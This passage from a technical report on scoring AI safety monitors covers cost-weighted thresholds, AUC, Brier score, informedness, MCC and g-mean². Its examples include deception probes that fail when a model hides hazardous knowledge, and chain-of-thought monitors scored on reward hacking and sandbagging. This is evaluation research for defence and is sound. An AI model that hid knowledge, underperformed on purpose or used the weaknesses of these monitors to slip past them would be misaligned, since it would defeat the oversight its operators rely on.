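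Their results support the choice. The logistic probe's recall at the default threshold was 0.10 or less on two of the test sets, one where the model hides that it knows the user's gender and one where it denies having hazardous knowledge. Recall at this one threshold shows only that the probe failed on both. The AUCs were between 0.40 and 0.56 on the first, which is close to chance, and 0.13 or 0.14 on the second, which is a strong signal in the wrong direction. Moustafa and colleagues infer that what the probe learned from plain fabrications points the opposite way when a model hides dangerous knowledge.

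Even here, AUC describes a particular probe, not everything the activations contain. Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on part of the hazardous-knowledge set itself, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. This probe reached an AUC of 0.94 or 0.95 on the rest of the set.

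## The cost view: choosing a score by what each error costs

An operator who deploys a monitor does something with each flag, such as sending the transcript to a reviewer, blocking a reply or stopping an agent. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, judges the monitor by what those actions lead to. If a false alarm costs a and a miss costs m, then

Total cost = FP × a + FN × m

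Reviewing a correct flag also takes time, so m is the harm of a miss minus the cost of the review that would have prevented it.

Supporters of this view argue that every score weighs the two errors, and that a general-purpose score leaves the weights implicit in its formula. Accuracy is the clearest example. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to ranking them by total cost with a and m equal. Few operators of a safety monitor would choose equal costs on purpose.

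### What the running monitor is worth

To compare monitors on the same cases, we need only the ratio r = m/a, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Measured in false alarms, the monitor in the running example costs 198 + 20r, never flagging costs 100r, and flagging everything costs 9,900. The monitor therefore beats never flagging only if r is above 198/80, or about 2.5, and beats flagging everything only if r is below 9,702/20, or about 485.

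| Monitor | F1 | MCC | Cost at r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cautious monitor | 0.423 | 0.474 | 79 | 221 | 718 | 7,108 | 71,008 |
| 100-flag monitor | 0.480 | 0.475 | 104 | 208 | 572 | 5,252 | 52,052 |
| Running example | 0.423 | 0.472 | 218 | 258 | 398 | 2,198 | 20,198 |
| Flags everything | 0.020 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

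The three middle monitors have nearly the same MCC, but at r = 10 the cautious monitor's errors cost 1.8 times as much as the running example's. F1 is highest for the 100-flag monitor, which has the lowest error cost only when r is between about 2.3 and 4.6.

Medical researchers often present the same information as net benefit, which here is (TP − FP/r) divided by the number of cases. With the running example's 80 catches and 198 false alarms, the numerator at r = 10 is 80 − 19.8 = 60.2. The monitor is worth as much as one that caught about 60 harmful transcripts and raised no false alarms.

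### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a monitor gives a transcript a calibrated probability p of being harmful. Passing it has an expected cost of p × m, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. Flagging is cheaper when

p > a/(a + m) = 1/(1 + r)

At r = 10 the threshold is 0.091, and at r = 100 it is 0.0099. An operator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag even transcripts that are 99% likely to be harmless.

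The limits of 2.5 and 485 follow from the same rule. About 28.8% of the items the running monitor flags are harmful, which equals 1/(1 + r) when r is about 2.5. About 0.21% of the items it passes are harmful, which equals 1/(1 + r) when r is about 485. When r is between those limits, the average flagged item is worth flagging and the average passed item is worth letting through.

If the scores are not calibrated, the operator can compute the total cost at each threshold on labelled data and choose the cheapest. The ROC plot shows this choice as a picture. At prevalence π, all points with the same total cost lie on a straight line with

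Slope = (1 − π)/(π × r)

In the running example the slope is 99/r, which is 9.9 at r = 10 and 0.99 at r = 100. Lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs, and the best threshold is the point where the curve touches the lowest-cost line it can reach. Rarer harm makes the lines steeper, which moves the best threshold towards fewer flags unless r rises too.

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, use these lines to explain what AUC leaves out. If one curve is above another everywhere, its monitor is the better choice whatever the costs. If the curves cross, the choice depends on where the lines touch them, and the monitor with the larger area can be the worse one. The two monitors that scored nine transcripts in the previous section both had an AUC of 0.80. The one that ranks a harmless transcript first makes only one error at its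 best threshold, a false alarm. The other can avoid false alarms only by missing two harmful transcripts, so its errors cost less only if a miss costs less than half as much as a false alarm.

### Why F1 and MCC match no fixed costs

Dyrland and colleagues make a more general argument against most popular scores. They assign a utility, or value, to each of the four outcomes and score a classifier by the average utility of its verdicts. The utilities must be independent of the counts, because otherwise we couldn't tell the value of one verdict without knowing all the others.

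Accuracy and recall fit this form on a fixed test set, but precision, F-beta and MCC do not, because each divides by a quantity that changes with the number of flags. Those three scores will therefore rank some pairs of classifiers in the wrong order, whatever the utilities are.

In the paper's example, a factory sorts electronic parts into long-lasting (the positive class) and short-lived. Each long-lasting part earns 15 if sorted correctly and loses 35 if missed. Each short-lived part earns 165 if sorted correctly but loses 335 if labeled long-lasting, because it wrecks the device it goes into.

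| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| TP share | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| FN share | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| FP share | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| TN share | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| MCC | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Average gain per part | 3.5 | −3.5 |

B scores much higher on both F1 and MCC, but it loses money. Relative to the correct verdict, a false positive costs 500 and a false negative only 50, so B's few extra false positives cost more than it saves by avoiding many false negatives. Changing beta would not help, because B has higher precision and higher recall and therefore scores higher on every F-beta.

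Accuracy also favours B, by 0.75 to 0.62. It matches a fixed set of utilities, but they are the wrong ones for this factory. A metric with the right mathematical form is therefore reliable only if its utilities are also roughly right.

Dyrland and colleagues estimated how often a score ranks two classifiers in the wrong order by simulating a million pairs with randomly chosen utilities. Accuracy was the best of the common scores they compared, and it misranked 8.7% of the pairs. Rough estimates of the utilities did better, misranking about 4% when their random errors were typically 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

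The simulation is less informative about which common score is best for a safety monitor. It drew each class's share evenly from 0 to 1 and treated the two classes alike, which favours accuracy. A monitor for rare harms, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, is very different from the average simulated case.

The argument also assumes that costs add up case by case. They may not if a review team can read only 100 transcripts a day. A false alarm then does little harm on a quiet day, but on a busy day it may keep the team from reading a harmful transcript. Flores and colleagues treat such decisions separately. When the number of reviews is fixed and known, they recommend measures such as the precision or recall obtained by reviewing that many of the highest-scoring cases.

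### Hand's objection to AUC

In 2009 the statistician David Hand objected that AUC implies different costs for different classifiers. As Flores and colleagues explain his argument, the AUC of a calibrated classifier reflects its average cost over thresholds distributed like the classifier's own scores. Each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio, so the scores determine which cost ratios are included in the average.

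Suppose two calibrated monitors read the same traffic, of which 1% is harmful. The first gives 90% of transcripts a score of 0.001 and the rest a score of 0.091. Its AUC puts nine-tenths of the weight on treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and one-tenth on treating it as 10 times as bad. The second gives half the transcripts a score of 0.005 and half a score of 0.015, so its AUC gives equal weight to ratios of about 200 and 66. The two AUCs therefore weight misses against false alarms differently, even though a miss does the same harm whichever monitor the operator buys.

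The reply is that AUC suits a different kind of decision, in which an operator flags a fixed share of the traffic. Choosing a threshold at random from a monitor's scores is then equivalent to choosing a review budget at random between nothing and all of the traffic, and that range is the same for every monitor. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend AUC when reviewers will handle a fixed number of cases but the number is still unknown or varies between deployments.

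This answers Hand's charge of inconsistency for operators with a review budget. But AUC averages over many budgets, including one for reading half of all transcripts, which is irrelevant to a team that can read only 3%. Hand's objection still holds for an operator who decides whether to block each request separately, with no budget linking the decisions.

### When the costs are unknown or disputed

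The cost view is hard to apply because few people can say what a missed harm costs, and those who can may disagree. But an operator doesn't need an exact figure, because a range of cost ratios is often enough to choose a monitor.

Suppose the people responsible agree only that a miss is as bad as r false alarms, with r between 10 and 100. Each monitor's total cost is a straight line in r, so a monitor with a lower total cost than another at both ends of the range also has a lower total cost everywhere between them. The running example has a lower total cost than the cautious monitor and the 100-flag monitor at both r = 10 and r = 100, so disagreement about r within this range doesn't affect the choice.

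If r can range from 3 to 10, its value determines which monitor is cheaper. The running example costs 50 more than the 100-flag monitor at r = 3, but 174 less at r = 10. An operator who wants to limit the cost of the worst mistake would choose the running example. Dyrland and colleagues would instead weight each possible set of utilities by its probability and use the average. If ratios of 3 and 10 are equally likely, the average is 6.5, and the running example is again the cheapest, at 328 against 390 for the 100-flag monitor.

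Averaging the costs in this way makes sense if the operator has to choose one threshold now. But an evaluator often has to recommend a monitor before its users have chosen thresholds to suit their own costs. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score for this situation. It is the mean squared difference between the monitor's predicted probability of harm and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The score is proportional to the monitor's average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1, provided each user chooses the threshold that fits their costs.

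Few researchers use the Brier score. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, examine 2,610 papers from the 2024 conferences ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). More than half of the papers on binary classification at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy, while CHIL papers favoured AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers reported the Brier score. Flores and colleagues see a mismatch between these choices and practice, because they think most real deployments involve separate decisions with uncertain thresholds.

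Assel and colleagues pointed out in a 2017 medical paper that the full Brier score averages over assumptions about costs that nobody holds. For a safety monitor, half of the thresholds from 0 to 1 imply that a false alarm is worse than a miss.

Flores and colleagues therefore restrict the average to a plausible range. For ratios from 10 to 100, the thresholds run from 0.0099 to 0.091. The evaluator raises every monitor score below 0.0099 to 0.0099, lowers every one above 0.091 to 0.091, and computes the Brier score. The evaluator then subtracts the Brier score that the true labels would get after the same adjustment, so a perfect monitor gets zero. Monitor scores of 0.5 and 0.9 now count the same, because both lead to a flag at every threshold in the range.

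Restricting the range of thresholds can reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about the risk at which to offer a preventive drug, with proposed thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. These thresholds imply that failing to treat a future cancer is as bad as roughly 32 to 59 unnecessary treatments. A model that its developers had adapted to a 2% threshold had the worst full Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. Over the disputed range, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. This is one dataset, but it shows that a model can look poor overall because of its performance at thresholds no doctor would use.

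After choosing a range, an evaluator still has to decide how to spread the weight within it. An even spread over thresholds from 0.0099 to 0.091 puts half the weight on ratios between 10 and about 19. Flores and colleagues also provide a bounded version of log loss, which spreads the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale of ratios and so puts half of it on ratios between 10 and about 32. An evaluator who takes a ratio of 100 as seriously as a ratio of 10 would probably prefer the bounded log loss.

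Both bounded scores require probabilities and penalize a monitor for poor calibration. This penalty is fair if users will set thresholds from their error costs alone, but too harsh if they will tune the threshold on labelled data, since tuning can correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Engineers who monitor vision systems have developed their own version of the cost view. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, consider monitors that watch another model and raise an alarm when its output seems wrong. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost to the monitor. In the simplest case, with n cases and equally serious errors, the running example gives

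Safety gain = TP/n = 0.0080

Residual hazard = FN/n = 0.0020

Availability cost = FP/n = 0.0198

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the prevalence, which is the hazard with no monitor. The total cost per case is m times the residual hazard plus a times the availability cost. Calculating it from recall and the false positive rate would also require the prevalence.

The general definitions replace the counts with estimates of what happens after each verdict, which can greatly change the result. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose monitor triggers the emergency brake when the pedestrian detector seems unreliable. When they scored the monitor as a detector of vision errors, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they scored it by accidents and driving time, its safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075, so it prevented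 only half of the accidents. Its availability cost was 0.800, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

They also tested a monitor that checks landing zones for a drone in an emergency. Its safety gain was 0.805 when they scored it zone by zone, but only 0.108 when they compared the zones where the drone would land. Rejecting a safe zone can leave the drone with nowhere safe to go, so a false alarm in such a system is a hazard. A score should include that hazard.

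Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the simple version to aircraft landing. A vision model looks for the runway in each image, and three monitors can reject an image. One checks the aircraft's position and angle, one checks whether the image resembles the training data, and one checks the vision model's internal features. On 2,212 synthetic test images, they found:

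| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The monitors catch largely different errors, since their combined safety gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains. But together they reject 31% of the images unnecessarily and still miss about half of the errors. Using all three has a lower total cost than using none only if a missed error costs more than 3.2 needless rejections (0.311/0.097), and a lower total cost than rejecting every image (availability cost 0.798) only if a missed error costs less than about 4.6. The corresponding limits for the running example are 2.5 and 485. A wrong runway position is surely worse than five discarded images, so these figures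 support Dario and colleagues' conclusion that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

They also tested the monitors on images with five kinds of artificial damage, at three levels each. In six of these 15 conditions, the image monitor had a residual hazard of zero. Its safety gain and availability cost added up to 1 in five of them and to 0.998 in the sixth, so it rejected every image or nearly every one. That may be the right response to severe damage, but a residual hazard of zero doesn't by itself show that the monitor can tell dangerous images from usable ones.

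### When a warning does not make the agent safer

The cost formula assumes that a correct flag prevents the harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tests this assumption with monitors that forecast the consequences of an agent's next action. A monitor either gives the agent its prediction as advice or blocks risky actions until the agent revises them. The tests covered digital office work and simulated household tasks, with four language models as agents.

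Advice often changed what the agents did without making it safer. In the digital tasks, agents changed the proposed action after 88% to 95% of the recorded warnings and other feedback, but the rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

The gate had a larger but inconsistent effect. In the digital tasks, it raised all four agents' scores for following safety rules by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, but its task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. In the household tasks, the share of runs that the benchmark confirmed as both safe and successful rose for only one of the four agents. With the gate, the models also processed about six times as much text in the digital tasks and three times as much in the household tasks, an increase that a confusion matrix does not include.

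More accurate warnings did not reliably help either. In the digital tasks, the researchers replaced the forecasts for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, with the results of trying each action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. When they replaced the forecasts' explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and the completion score fell by 10.5. The gate kept its original risk judgments in that test, so the result mainly shows that the explanations contributed little to safety.

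Reversing the monitor's judgments gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but the completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. An evaluator who looked only at the safety score would choose the reversed monitor, but one who also considered the lost work would probably reject it.

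## Other measures that follow from the counts, and how to recover the counts

A developer who tests a monitor seldom knows how serious a miss will be for each operator who might use it, or how common harm will be in that operator's traffic. No single score can suit every operator. But every score at a fixed threshold can be calculated from the same four counts, so a developer who publishes TP, FN, FP and TN lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

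An operator can calculate recall and the false positive rate from the counts, then use them to estimate precision at a different prevalence. Someone comparing several tests can add their counts together and compute F1 for the pooled cases, which generally differs from the average of the tests' F1 scores. The counts also show how much data is behind each rate. A recall of 0.80 is stronger evidence when it comes from 100 harmful transcripts than from ten. Counts at one threshold aren't enough to calculate the ROC curve, which requires counts at many thresholds, or the Brier score, which requires the monitor's scores themselves.

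The table gives the main measures that the report has not yet covered in detail. The last column follows Baygin and colleagues, who sorted 22 measures by whether they change with prevalence when recall and the false positive rate stay fixed. Half of them change.

| Measure | Formula | Running example | Changes with prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | FP/(TP + FP) | 0.712 | yes |
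| Negative predictive value | TN/(TN + FN) | 0.998 | yes |
| Threat score | TP/(TP + FP + FN) | 0.268 | yes |
| Markedness | precision + negative predictive value − 1 | 0.286 | yes |
| Informedness | recall − false positive rate | 0.780 | no |
| Positive likelihood ratio | recall/false positive rate | 40 | no |
| Negative likelihood ratio | miss rate/specificity | 0.204 | no |
| g-mean² | recall × specificity | 0.784 | no |

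### What a flag or a pass tells the operator

The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus precision. People often confuse it with the false positive rate because both have FP in the numerator. The false discovery rate (0.712 here) divides FP by the number of flags, while the false positive rate (0.02) divides it by the number of harmless cases. Their alternative names are also easy to confuse, since weather forecasters call the false discovery rate the "false alarm ratio" and many writers on monitors call the false positive rate the "false alarm rate".

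One equation connects the two:

False discovery rate/precision = (false positive rate/recall) × (harmless cases/harmful cases)

In the running example this is (0.02/0.80) × 99 = 2.475, or about two and a half wrong flags for each correct one. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the same monitor would have one wrong flag for every 40 correct ones.

The negative predictive value is the share of passes that are correct. It is 0.998 for the running monitor, but a monitor that passes every transcript would score 0.990. Its complement, the false omission rate, is easier to interpret. Of the transcripts that the running monitor passes, 0.21% are harmful, compared with 1% of all transcripts, so a passed transcript is about a fifth as likely to be harmful as a transcript chosen at random.

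Likelihood ratios separate the evidence in a verdict from the prevalence. Before the monitor reads a transcript, the odds that it is harmful are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Among flagged transcripts the odds are TP to FP. Since TP is recall times the number of harmful cases and FP is the false positive rate times the number of harmless ones,

Odds after a flag = odds before × (recall/false positive rate)

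A flag therefore multiplies the odds by 40, giving odds of 40 to 99, which correspond to the precision of 0.288. A pass multiplies them by 0.204, giving odds of about 1 to 485. If 10% of an operator's traffic were harmful, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and rise to 40 to 9 after a flag, for a precision of 0.816. This assumes that the harmful and harmless cases are of the same kinds as in the test.

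The positive likelihood ratio is unstable when there are few false alarms. The cautious monitor, which caught 29 harmful transcripts with 8 false alarms, has a ratio of about 359. With 4 false alarms the ratio would be about 718, and with none it would be infinite.

### The threat score ranks monitors as F1 does

The threat score is a rescaled F1, as mentioned earlier, and the proof takes two lines. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so

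2 − F1 = 2(TP + FP + FN)/(2TP + FP + FN)

F1/(2 − F1) = TP/(TP + FP + FN)

When F1 rises, the numerator on the left grows and the denominator shrinks, so the threat score rises too. Any two monitors therefore have the same order on both measures.

F1 and the threat score rank monitors the same way when each monitor has one confusion matrix, but averages over several matrices can rank them differently. Suppose one monitor has an F1 of 0.50 in each of two categories of harm, and another has 0.10 and 0.88. The first has the higher average F1 (0.50 against 0.49), but the second has the higher average threat score (0.42 against 0.33), because the threat score rises faster with F1 when F1 is high.

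### Finley's tornado forecasts

The threat score and informedness both date from an 1884 argument about tornado forecasts. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had begun predicting whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured a tornado in the next several hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the argument that followed when Finley published accuracy figures above 95%.

Writers usually give Finley's counts as 28, 72, 23 and 2,680, and the rows of his original table confirm them. His correct tornado forecasts were 6 in March, 11 in April, and 8 and 3 in two sets of forecasts for May, which makes 28 out of 100. He predicted no tornado 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times. (Murphy corrected a misprint in one of the row totals, but it doesn't affect the four counts.)

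| | Tornado forecast | No tornado forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | TP = 28 | FN = 23 | 51 |
| No tornado | FP = 72 | TN = 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Total | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

The counts are more certain than the labels they are based on. Finley relied on reports from more than 800 stations and acknowledged that the reports were incomplete, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

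G. K. Gilbert, a geologist, replied within two months. Finley's accuracy was 96.6%, but Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. He instead divided the 28 hits by the 123 occasions when a tornado was forecast or observed, which gave 0.228. Forecasters now call this ratio the threat score. Gilbert wasn't satisfied with it either, because the same ratio for the "no tornado" forecasts was 0.966.

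He therefore subtracted the hits that luck would produce. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits, and removing these from the top and bottom of the fraction gives

(28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216

This corrected score is the same for both classes. In the running example, the correction lowers the threat score from 0.268 to 0.262.

In November the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different approach in *Science*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made a share i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random made the rest, and asked what value of i would produce the observed counts. If the guesser predicts a tornado with probability g, then

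Recall = i + (1 − i)g

False positive rate = (1 − i)g

Subtracting the second from the first leaves i. So Peirce's measure is recall minus the false positive rate, or informedness, and for Finley it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Likewise, the running example's informedness of 0.78 means that its counts are what we would expect from a monitor that was given the correct label for 78% of transcripts and flagged 9% of the others at random. Real monitors don't work like this, but the comparison makes the number concrete. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, an early version of the cost view.

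Later researchers kept reinventing these measures. Murphy counts at least two rediscoveries of Gilbert's first ratio, which was named the threat score in 1949 and the critical success index in 1975. Peirce's measure has also been called Youden's index, the true skill statistic and, most recently, informedness. An unfamiliar name in a paper on monitors may therefore refer to an old measure, and checking the formula will show whether it does.

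Some meteorologists in the 1880s and 1890s preferred full tables of counts to a single score. Wladimir Köppen called the measures of Gilbert and Peirce ingenious but one-sided, and thought summing up a forecast in one number was nearly as hopeless as summing up a person or a nation that way. He preferred the full tables of forecasts and outcomes that the German marine observatory had compiled since 1886. Henry Clayton, working near Boston, recommended similar tables in 1889 because they showed where the forecasts were weakest and let anyone apply a formula afterwards. Finley's tornado forecasts illustrate the first reason. Only 6 of his 43 for March were correct, compared with 8 of 10 in one of the May sets, a difference that the pooled counts hide.

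People can misread a score even when they have the counts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, divides TP × TN by FP × FN to get an odds ratio of about 45, but wrongly interprets this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. Those odds are 28 to 72. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado after a tornado forecast divided by the odds of one after a forecast of no tornado. The running monitor's odds ratio is 196, although most of its flags are wrong.

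### Informedness, markedness and MCC

Informedness is the fraction of harmful cases that the monitor flags minus the fraction of harmless cases that it flags. Markedness is the fraction of flagged cases that are harmful minus the fraction of passed cases that are harmful, which in the running example is 0.288 − 0.002 = 0.286.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between labels and flags, combines the two. Write D for TP × TN − FP × FN. Putting each difference over a common denominator gives

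Informedness = D/[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)]

Markedness = D/[(TP + FP)(FN + TN)]

Multiplying them gives D² over the product of all four totals, which is the square of the MCC formula. So

MCC² = informedness × markedness

In the running example, the product of informedness and markedness is 0.78 × 0.2857 = 0.2229, and its square root, 0.472, is the MCC. For Finley's forecasts, the product is 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142, which is the score Doolittle gave them in the 1880s. When MCC is negative, informedness and markedness are both negative too.

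The identity explains why three very different monitors had nearly the same MCC.

| Monitor | Informedness | Markedness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.780 | 0.286 | 0.472 |
| 100-flag monitor | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Cautious monitor | 0.289 | 0.777 | 0.474 |

The running example catches much more of the harm, while the cautious monitor's flags are much more reliable. MCC treats these as equal achievements.

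Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, argues for informedness. He objects that recall, precision, F1 and accuracy are all biased, and that a system with lower informedness can appear better on any of them. For instance, the cautious monitor has higher accuracy and precision than the running example and practically the same F1, but less than half the informedness. Informedness is also zero for any monitor that flags at random, including one that flags everything or nothing, for which MCC is zero only by convention.

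Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, reply that informedness does not measure whether the flags can be trusted. Their argument also applies to balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, because it equals (informedness + 1)/2. One of their cases has a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 on very unbalanced data. At the running example's prevalence of 0.01, a monitor with these rates would have an informedness of 0.94, but only one flag in six would be correct and its MCC would be about 0.40.

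They express the relationship as

MCC = informedness × √{[p(1 − p)]/[q(1 − q)]}

where p is the prevalence and q is the share of cases flagged. In the running example p is 0.01 and q is 0.0278, so the factor is 0.605. Two monitors with the same informedness can therefore have different MCCs if one flags more often, and the two measures can rank monitors in opposite orders.

But Chicco and colleagues concede that it may be best to ignore MCC and markedness when the prevalence in a test set is arbitrary, because these scores then give little information about the population of interest. This is often the case, as when a medical dataset has however many healthy controls the researchers happened to recruit. Prevalence is also arbitrary in many safety benchmarks, where developers choose the mix of harmful and harmless cases, so informedness is a better measure than MCC for those benchmarks.

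Informedness still weights misses against false alarms, in a ratio set by the class sizes rather than by a judgment of how harmful each error is. In the running example it equals 1 − (99 × FN + FP)/9,900, so it ranks monitors as if one miss were as bad as 99 false alarms. On a balanced test set, it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

A monitor that caught 99 of the 100 harmful transcripts with 1,700 false alarms would have an informedness of 0.818, higher than the running example's 0.780, but an MCC of only 0.21. It would catch 19 more harmful transcripts than the running example and raise 1,502 more false alarms, about 79 for each extra catch. Choosing it for its higher informedness is therefore right only for an operator who thinks one miss is worse than 79 false alarms. Chicco and colleagues accept that neither informedness nor MCC can be as informative as the full confusion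 matrix, and an operator who has the counts doesn't have to choose between the two scores.

### Scoring monitors of model reasoning

Researchers have recently adopted another product of two rates, g-mean², to score monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes the measure from 2025 work by Melody Guan and colleagues and describes it as recall times specificity, which is the square of their geometric mean. For the running example, it is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784.

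G-mean² is zero for a monitor that flags everything, because its specificity is zero, and for one that flags nothing, because its recall is zero. This makes g-mean² harder to game than F1 on a balanced test set. G-mean² does not depend on prevalence, so it can be high even when precision is low.

Multiplying out the two rates shows how close the measure is to informedness:

g-mean² = informedness + miss rate × false positive rate

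In the running example the last term is 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004. The difference matters more for weak monitors. Flagging cases at random gives an informedness of 0, but g-mean² is 0.25 if half of all cases are flagged and 0.09 if a tenth are, so no single value of g-mean² means "no better than chance".

In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used g-mean² to compare their reasoning monitor, also called OwlSight, with general language models and guard models on 11 kinds of behaviour. When each monitor received a specific description of what to look for, OwlSight had the highest average, 0.696. It scored only 0.180 on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Flagging half the cases at random would score higher, but OwlSight could still be better than chance, because a recall of 0.20 with a specificity of 0.90 would give the same score and an informedness of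 0.10. QwenGuard, a guard model, scored 0.00 on seven of the 11 behaviours. It probably flagged almost nothing, since it was designed for other kinds of harm, but flagging almost everything would give the same score.

Some studies use a version of g-mean² that doesn't come from a confusion matrix. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, added a misleading cue to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A monitor read the model's reasoning to detect whether the cue had influenced the model. The model would sometimes have chosen that answer without the cue, so nobody can label an individual response as a true case of influence. Researchers therefore adjust the recall term.

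*Value Leakage* (2026) computes adjusted recall by dividing the monitor's flag rate on responses that match the cue by the smallest share of those responses that the cue must have caused, and caps the result at 1. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. The cue must then have caused at least (0.60 − 0.20)/0.60, or two-thirds, of the suggested answers. If the monitor flags half of all the suggested answers, the adjusted recall is 0.50/0.667 = 0.75.

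This figure is optimistic because it assumes that every flag fell on an answer the cue had caused. If the monitor instead flagged all the answers the model would have given without the cue, a third of the total, it caught only a quarter of the rest. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the adjusted rate is in general an upper bound on recall for the responses the cue caused, and that more samples won't necessarily close the gap. It proposes reporting a second g-mean² that uses the lower bound instead.

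The adjusted score is also unreliable when the cue has little effect. OpenAI now reports g-mean² in the documents that accompany its reasoning models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the score was misleading. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the score appeared to fall late in a training run. By then the cue had almost no effect, so the score mostly reflected problems where chance had produced an apparent effect.

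They remedy this by using 60% of the samples for each problem to decide whether the cue had an effect, and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. They withhold the score if fewer than 10% of problems qualify, so the late part of the sandbagging run has no reportable score. For tests with ordinary labels, they require at least three positive cases, which is very few for estimating recall.

Publishing the separate rates helps here too. *Value Leakage* reports them, and in one experiment specificity was close to 1 for every model, so readers can tell that the differences in g-mean² came almost entirely from the adjusted recall.

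### From scores back to counts

Many papers publish scores but not counts. A reader can often reverse the formulas, starting with precision and F-beta. Solving the F-beta formula for recall gives

Recall = b² × F-beta × precision/[(1 + b²) × precision − F-beta]

where b is beta and must be above zero. The running example's precision of 0.2878 and F2 of 0.5900 give 4 × 0.5900 × 0.2878/(5 × 0.2878 − 0.5900) = 0.80.

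Precision and recall fix three of the counts relative to each other. For every true positive there are x = 1/precision − 1 false positives and y = 1/recall − 1 false negatives, which here are 2.475 and 0.25. The number of true negatives per true positive, t, is still unknown, and MCC supplies it:

MCC²/(precision × recall) = (t − xy)²/[(t + x)(t + y)]

This is a quadratic equation in t, and the sign of MCC shows which root to use. As long as the monitor makes some errors, MCC rises steadily as t grows, so only one value of t fits. In the running example, t is 121.275. The four counts are therefore in the ratio 1 to 0.25 to 2.475 to 121.275, and these terms add up to 125. If the test set had 10,000 transcripts, TP must be 10,000/125 = 80, and multiplying the other three terms by 80 gives the other counts.

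The method fails for a perfect monitor, because precision, recall and MCC are all 1 no matter how many harmless cases it passed. It also fails if TP is zero, since precision and recall are then zero whatever the other counts are.

Rounding is a bigger problem in practice. Suppose a reader knows that the monitor had 80 true positives, 20 misses and 198 false alarms, but the paper gives MCC as 0.47. The true value could be anywhere from 0.465 to 0.475, so there could be between about 5,000 and 15,700 true negatives, with prevalence falling from 1.9% to 0.6% across that range. A third decimal place narrows the range to between about 9,000 and 10,300 true negatives. The ranges are wide because MCC is already near 0.480, its limit for these three counts, so extra true negatives barely change it.

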